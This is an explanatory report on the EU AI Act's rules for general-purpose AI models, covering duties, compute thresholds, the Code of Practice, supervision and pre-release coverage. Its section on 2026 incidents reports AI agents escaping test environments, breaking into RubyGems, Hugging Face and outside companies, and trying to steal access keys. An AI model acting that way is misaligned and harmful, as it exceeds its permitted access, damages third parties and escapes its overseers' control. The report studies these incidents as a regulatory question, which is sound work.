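# Governance gaps in the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models: documentation, enforcement and the AI Office

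## How the AI Act regulates general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions cover finished AI products and their uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, but Chapter V covers the underlying general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI supply them for use in many different products. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new GPAI models have had to document them, respect copyright and, for the most capable models, control the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and acts through its AI Office.

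### Models and systems

An AI system, in the Act's sense, is a working product or service. Under Article 3(1), whose current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component of such a system. It needs further parts before it becomes one, and Recital 97, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act, has a user interface as its example. (Recitals are the explanatory notes that precede the articles of an EU law.)

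Suppose one company trains a language model and sells access to it over the internet. A second company, which makes software for personnel departments, connects its product to the model, writes instructions for comparing CVs with a job description, and adds a screen that shows recruiters a ranked list. The first company is the provider of a GPAI model and has the duties in Chapter V, whatever its customers do with the model. The second is a downstream provider, and its recruitment tool is an AI system.

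That system is high-risk under the Act because Annex III lists employment screening as a sensitive use. Its maker will need a risk management system, logs, human oversight and an entry in an EU database, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. If the first company built the recruitment tool itself, it would have both sets of duties. OpenAI is in that position with ChatGPT because it makes both the chatbot and the models inside it.

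The boundary between models and systems is not always this clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that laws assign different duties based on terms from an earlier period of machine learning, which fit today's language models badly. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, are the obvious example. The Commission says an agent will typically contain a GPAI model and also be an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. This leaves open who is responsible for a use that nobody designed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of a general agent platform whose customers start using it to screen job applicants, and finds no official guidance on whether the employment entry in Annex III covers the platform.

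### Why a product-safety law has a chapter on models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on models. It was a product-safety law, with a conformity assessment system that the Commission adapted from existing EU product rules, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Such a law sets obligations according to what a product is for, so a tool that screens job applicants would face strict obligations and a spam filter would face none.

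Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) observe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a general-purpose model is hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories because it has no particular purpose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also gives a practical reason to examine the model itself: capabilities arise in training, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all. For example, an inspector examining a recruitment tool would learn whether it ranks women fairly, but would have no reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

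*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) dates the first warnings about this gap to August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that issued one of those warnings and helped shape the eventual provisions, so this is a participant's account. The European Parliament's summary of the negotiations, *Artificial intelligence act*, supports its outline. According to the summary, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own layered scheme in June 2023.

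A 2023 document from the Council of the EU contrasts the Council's article on general-purpose *systems* that might end up in high-risk products with Parliament's article on foundation *models*, then the usual term for large general-purpose models. The talks nearly failed in November 2023. Germany, France and Italy opposed Parliament's strict approach, and the Council favoured codes of conduct, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. In December, after a session of about 36 hours, negotiators agreed on lighter duties for all models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The final text also gives a voluntary code a large role in showing compliance, which partly meets the three governments' demands.

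### The duties

Four duties apply to every provider of a GPAI model under Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text.

- The provider must write technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and supply it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- It must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations.
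- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content on which it trained the model.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) public are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not cover GPAI models with systemic risk, the Act's upper tier. A model is presumed to belong to this tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in which the Act measures computation. The Commission can also designate individual models.

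Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers in the upper tier four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, and threats to fundamental rights.

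### Who supervises whom

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal personality. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, and it can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines. It had more than 125 staff in July 2026, by Uuk's count, and its planned headcount was over 140.

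The Act provides for three advisory bodies. The AI Board consists of member state representatives and coordinates how the member states apply the Act. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes it as a coordination hub rather than an enforcer. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, who cannot have ties to AI providers. They advise on classifying and evaluating models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. An Advisory Forum supplies technical expertise to the Board and the Commission, as *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) explains.

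National authorities deal mainly with AI systems. Each member state needs a market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on systems, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify them. In the recruitment example, the AI Office supervises the model company and a national regulator supervises the maker of the tool. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both. The Office already had some powers over such systems under the original Act. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, gave the Office sole responsibility for them.

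### The timetable

The dates come from Articles 111 and 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
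| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 113 sets the dates that left a year between the start of model providers' duties and the start of enforcement. It brought forward the chapter on models to August 2025 but left out Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. The section on supervising those providers is in Chapter IX, which kept the general starting date of August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office collected information and held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies.

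A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. One company may therefore be selling a model from July 2025 for which the duties do not yet apply, alongside a successor from that autumn for which they applied from the first day. The law firm WSGR advises providers to work out which of their models are already subject to the rules and to record their reasoning.

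The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026 to systems listed in Annex III and in August 2027 to those in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is officially known, explains in its recitals that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their own governance. The Omnibus also gave providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on their output. It did not change when enforcement against model providers starts. For sixteen months, the AI Office can therefore examine the language model in the recruitment example while the high-risk rules for the tool itself do not yet apply. The tool's maker is still subject to the Act's outright bans, one of which covers most systems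 that infer employees' emotions at work.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and leave unclear what counts as an adequate evaluation or copyright policy. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides more detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with nearly a thousand stakeholders taking part. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 and are for all providers. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with models in the upper tier.

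The Code is voluntary, and the binding rules are in the Act. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) is available. Providers that follow such a standard will be legally presumed to comply. The Code carries no such presumption, though the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Providers that do not use it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

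Signing the Code changes how the European Commission supervises a provider. In its *General FAQ* on the Code, the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. It expects other providers to report their measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

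The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one organisations that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Euronews, 2025) quotes a statement by its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, who complained of legal uncertainties and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still comply with Articles 53 and 55.

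### Four kinds of gap

Uuk, who defends the Act, concedes that its effectiveness will depend on implementation, institutional capacity and the political will to enforce difficult decisions. Without these, a sound rule might achieve little. The Act can also fail because a rule is missing, or because a rule leaves the regulator without the facts or the legal means to act. These four kinds of failure call for different remedies.

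- A *coverage gap* exists where no duty applies to a model or activity that poses the risk in question. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model that could lower the barriers to making bioweapons, falls outside the upper tier as the Act and the Commission's guidelines now stand.
- An *information gap* exists where a duty applies but the regulator cannot see whether the provider fulfils it. Article 53 obliges providers to hand over their technical documentation only on request, so the AI Office may never have read the file on a given model.
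- A *power gap* exists where the regulator sees a problem and lacks the legal means to act on it. The AI Office needs national authorities for coercive measures on a member state's territory, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes.
- A *capacity gap* exists where the legal means are there but the staff, money or will to use them is not. Fourteen of the 27 member states had named no national authority at all by the deadline for doing so, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

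## Which models and which companies are covered

Chapter V applies to a company only if it is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Act defines "provider" and "general-purpose AI model" broadly, and most of the figures companies use come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

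### What makes a model general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), a GPAI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" regardless of how its provider markets it, and can be integrated into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range. The Commission considered a list of tasks unworkable, so it chose an indicative test based on computation and type of output. A model meets the test if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

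The compute threshold is based on Recital 98, which treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and was trained on a large amount of data. To convert this into compute, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after dropping several small reference models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research.

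The indicative test allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets the test, because it generates text and exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold. It is still not a GPAI model, since it performs only one narrow task. A weather model trained with the same amount of compute, by contrast, does not meet the test at all. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is a GPAI model if it can perform a wide range of tasks well.

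A narrow model can still be dangerous. If a biology model such as ESM3 is too specialised to be general-purpose, its provider has no duties under Chapter V. The Commission also cannot move it into the upper tier, because Article 52(4) lets it designate only general-purpose models.

### One model or several, and whose

AI companies release new versions of their models every few months. The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities) as a single model. The Commission explains in its FAQ that it wanted legal certainty and could not find a good boundary between minor and major changes.

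As a result, a release with a new name in late 2026 may legally be a model from before August 2025, in which case the August 2027 deadline for older models applies. The Commission acknowledges this and adds that identifying such cases may require non-public technical details. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to a report by the news site heise cited in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

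Under Article 3(3), the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, free or for payment. The company need not be based in the EU. If a bank commissions a model from a laboratory and then markets it under the bank's name, the bank is the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. An employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market is not a provider.

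### The upper tier

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that contain it. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The standard therefore rises as the best models improve, and the Commission confirms that it is not a fixed level of capability.

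Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an earlier Q&A, training a model at this level cost an estimated tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing such models.

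For many language models, a provider can estimate the compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process each token.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. The model reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

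A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. The guidelines' example uses Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and running at half that speed. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. For the larger model in the example, that range is 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, so the true value could be above or below the 10^25 threshold. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25.

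The estimate also depends on which compute a provider has to include. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the guidelines make several exceptions.

| Counts towards the threshold | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Generating private synthetic (machine-made) training data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
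| Training any existing weights that the provider merges into the model | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something |

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for the upper tier, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies allocate chips long before training, so the Commission expects them to estimate compute before pre-training starts, and a notification can therefore come before the model exists. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use,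 because later fine-tuning may take the model over the threshold.

Article 51(1)(a) places a model in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. Read literally, Article 52 would require a provider to notify the Commission of a model that matches the best ones but was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission, however, says that providers of models below 10^25 FLOP are "not expected to notify" and have no upper-tier duties unless it designates their model. This gives companies a clear rule but leaves the Commission to find highly capable models below the threshold by itself.

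When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should submit benchmark results or forecasts, and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's architecture and training data. It cannot rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model whose risks have been mitigated still presents those risks. The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

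The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and the tools it can access. The duties start when the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

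### Companies that modify a model

Many European companies adapt existing models rather than train their own. A company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines apply this test only to downstream companies and always treat the original developer's further work as part of the same model.

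For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, a fairly large set of specialised documents, takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 20,000 of the original compute. The European Commission accordingly describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson explaining that businesses that make small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

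A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original's training compute has to document only its changes and the data it used for them. If the original was classed as posing systemic risk, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is in the upper tier, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. This is strange for the largest models, because not knowing the original compute lowers the threshold. If the original took 10^27 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP on its modification before it becomes a provider, while a company that does not know becomes one at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of that amount.

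The rule's weakness is that it assumes small amounts of compute make small changes. The Commission observed in its earlier questions and answers that people can more easily circumvent or remove a model's safeguards once it is openly available. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests about weapons changes its risk considerably but takes very little compute. Someone who did this would meet the underlying legal test, a significant change in systemic risk, but would fall below the compute threshold that companies actually check.

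### Hard cases

**Learning from a larger model's outputs.** Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by a much larger one, a technique called distillation. The training takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the larger model has 500 billion parameters and its outputs are private, generating them adds about 2 × 10^24, for a total of around 2.1 × 10^24, well below the upper tier. The compute used to train the larger model, which may have been 10^26 FLOP, doesn't count, even though the small model has learned from the result. If the outputs are public, the total falls to 1.2 × 10^23, barely enough to pass the test for a GPAI model.

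When a company distils one of its own models into a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller one counts as a new model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make this hard to determine, but do not say how to classify the result.

A model often gives better answers when it uses more computation after deployment, for example to reason at length or to make many attempts and keep the best. The compute threshold covers only activities before deployment, so it includes training a model to reason but not the reasoning the model later does for customers. It also excludes gains from software that lets a model plan steps and call other programs. The Commission has acknowledged that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risks for this kind of reason, and that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it considers designating a model. The compute test does not require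 providers to report such gains in capability.

**Several fine-tuners in a chain.** If three companies modify the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model one after another, each using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, they add three quarters of the original compute together, but none of them exceeds the one-third threshold alone. The guidelines compare "the modification" with "the original model" and have no rule for adding up successive modifications. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. That reasoning also applies to the chain, but no modifier in it takes the original provider's place.

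A single modifier can produce a similar gap. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a second company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for the upper tier. The second company is not a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's model never crossed the threshold, so under the wording of the guidelines nobody has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still find that the modification was significant, since the one-third figure is only an indicator.

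A developer that releases an open-weight model outside the EU has still placed it on the EU market if people in the EU can download the weights from a repository. If the developer supplies the model only outside the EU, but another company builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission regards the model as placed on the EU market at that point, with the original developer as provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products for the EU market. The company that sells the product then becomes the model's provider.

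The rule is meant to ensure that every model in the EU has a provider. In practice, a small software company in Lyon could have to describe the training data of a model trained by a laboratory on another continent, with no right to see the laboratory's records. If the model is in the upper tier, the company must also assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models below the upper tier are exempt from the two documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about the training data or how the provider handled copyright.

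A model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. Many models that people call open do not meet these conditions. A licence that limits use to research or non-commercial purposes disqualifies a model, as does one that requires a separate licence above a certain number of monthly users. The licence may require attribution and place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

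The model must also be free of charge in a broad sense. A provider loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. It also loses the exemption if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless it needs the data strictly for security. It can sell optional support or a premium version as long as the model itself remains freely available.

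The exemption rests on the idea that openness already provides transparency. This is partly true, as anyone can run and test a model whose weights are public. But the exemption also frees the provider from documenting the computational resources used in training, which nobody can determine from the weights alone. An open model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the upper tier and has no exemption. If its provider estimates slightly less, the AI Office may have no document against which to check the estimate.

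### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The case against the threshold is that a fixed number will miss some dangerous models and, as the leading companies train ever larger models, catch more and more unremarkable ones. The upper tier is meant to catch models that could cause large-scale harm, which depends on what a model can do and how many people use it. Training compute predicts what a model can do only as long as methods stay the same, but methods improve, so a given capability needs less compute each year. Some capability also comes from sources that the threshold leaves out, such as distillation and extra computation when the model is used.

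The Commission concedes much of this. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the Act itself foresees that the line will become outdated. Under Article 51(3), in the wording that Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary, for instance because of better algorithms. (A delegated act lets the Commission change specified details of a law without a full legislative procedure.)

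An American debate over a proposed threshold of the same size shows how far the EU's threshold has fallen behind the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in late November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models and would burden smaller developers. Sacks was arguing against a regulation, but the gap he described matters for the EU too. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can now argue plausibly that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts such arguments, the tier will narrow towards the most advanced models, even though a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better one appears.

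The case for using compute as the threshold is practical. Companies know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, whereas benchmark scores are available only afterwards. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number, which small companies can calculate cheaply. The threshold is not decisive on its own, since a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

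Allowing rebuttal is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers unremarkable models, although rebuttal takes each provider time and the duties apply in the meantime. Designation works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the Commission must first learn that such a model exists, and the provider's duties begin only once it is designated. By then people may already have downloaded the weights. A compute threshold is defensible as an early warning, provided that the Commission also actively searches for dangerous models below it.

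The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled an international pool of experts between September 2024 and June 2025 and released six external studies in October 2025. One examines compute thresholds, and another sets out a framework for categorising models as general-purpose. A third proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and a fourth assesses how safety benchmarks can help to evaluate systemic risk. The fifth considers a model's reach as a criterion, and the sixth proposes using changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it is a new model. The Joint Research Centre presents the studies together as a view in which compute is one factor among several.

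This work informed the guidelines, but their numerical tests still use compute. The study on behaviour offers the most direct alternative to the one-third rule. A behavioural test could catch fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards using little compute, and it could exempt a company whose modification used a lot of compute but changed little. However, somebody would have to test the model before and after the modification, while a company can simply calculate how much compute it used. The Commission has said it will keep looking for other criteria and may take benchmarks into account in future.

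### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of GPAI models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no deadline. On 25 October 2026, the Commission's page on Article 52 linked to the guidelines but to no list. In April 2026, its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explains how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment, showed neither a list nor any designation. The Commission could have announced a decision elsewhere, but neither page confirms a list or a designation. Claims on unofficial websites that the Commission has listed or designated particular models are unreliable unless they point to a Commission decision.

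The AI Office appears to have a working view of which providers belong in the upper tier. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that when the Office sent those requests in August 2026, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Customers and researchers lack this information, so a company choosing between two models cannot look up whether either provider has upper-tier duties, and an outside expert cannot point out a model that the Commission has overlooked. The Commission could fix this by naming the models, without any change to the Act, since trade secrets may justify withholding a compute figure but hardly the name of a model already on sale.

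## Whether the Act reaches models before release

Only providers have duties under Chapter V of the Act, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the EU market. Developers train, test and use their models for months before selling them. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. The European Commission and several lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to the models at that stage.

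### The incidents of 2026

RubyGems distributes packages of ready-made code for the programming language Ruby. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems thought the traffic was an attack, stopped registering new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages as malicious. The agents also ran code on its documentation servers and tried to steal users' access keys. Smaller bursts followed in late May and June. The packages were collecting data that was already public, such as the meeting calendars of London councils.

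Three researchers published the connection to OpenAI in September, based on evidence they called circumstantial, such as the "oai" in the names of hundreds of the packages. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had taken part, and it described their tasks as benign. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) treats the incident as an escape from a testing environment.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the models involved, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report, cited in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). The incident affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*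 (2026).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations the same summer. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model found information online and guessed login details, treating the companies as part of the exercise.

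These accounts do not show which of the models, if any, were on sale in the EU at the time, and the Commission has declined to say which versions of OpenAI's models were.

### Placing on the market

Under Article 3(9), placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making available as supply for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the Act defines neither "supply" nor "commercial activity", so lawyers take their meaning from other EU product rules.

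Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in January. Its staff start using the model in February, ten European companies get a free trial in March, and the public launch follows in April. The laboratory places the model on the market in March at the latest, because the trial is a supply to customers in the course of business. Whether the staff's use in February already counts as placing it on the market is disputed.

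The Act can also apply to an AI system when a company puts it into service. Under Article 3(11), a company does this when it supplies the system to a user for first use, or for its "own use in the Union". A bank that builds a recruitment tool and uses it only on its own applicants has therefore put a system into service without selling anything. Article 2(1)(a) covers both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for GPAI models. It has no express rule for a laboratory that does not release its model.

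### The exclusion for research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on models or systems before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a GPAI model contains a matching exception for research models. According to Recital 25, the exclusion ends when the result of the research reaches the market or enters service.

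It is unclear whether Article 2(8) exempts all work before deployment or only some of it. Pistillo divides this work into planning and experiments, pre-training, and the later training that makes a raw model useful and safe. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act* records that stakeholders have asked the Commission for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice.

The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes testing in real-world conditions from the exclusion. The 2024 text of Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The testing must aim to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. A hospital's trial of an uncertified diagnostic tool on its patients fits this definition well.

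An agent that breaks out of a simulated environment fits the Act's definition of real-world testing badly, because nobody planned a real-world trial and breaking into Hugging Face was not the agent's intended purpose. The Gemini test comes somewhat closer, since the model could evidently reach real companies over the internet, but Google was measuring the model's hacking ability, not a product's conformity with the Act. Losing the exclusion for pre-release testing would also not be enough to create a duty under Chapter V, which applies only to providers that have placed a GPAI model on the market.

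Article 2(6) separately excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo looks for the limits of this exclusion in the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. That law defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour, but not a model that helps to improve the next commercial model.

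Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific. Purpose is a more useful test, though it too becomes unclear when a scientific finding ends up in a product. On this reading, calling something a research model would not exempt it. OpenAI would have to show that it built the internal model involved in the Hugging Face incident solely for science.

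### Use inside the company

Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Developers increasingly use internal models to build their successors, so Andrš considers it especially important whether the Act applies before release.

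Under Recital 97, the Act's main text on the subject, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. A model that summarises the company's meetings meets both conditions. One that screens its job applicants does not, because it affects their rights, and one that writes much of the code for a product on sale in the EU probably does not, because that work is essential for providing the product. The recital adds that GPAI models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

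Pistillo builds an argument for coverage on another sentence of the same recital:

1. A bare model can do little, so a company builds it into an internal system, such as a coding agent with access to files and tools.
2. When the company gives this system to staff in the EU for their work, it puts the system into service for its own use in the Union.
3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has integrated it into its own system and put that system into service.
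4. The duties in Chapter V therefore apply to the model.

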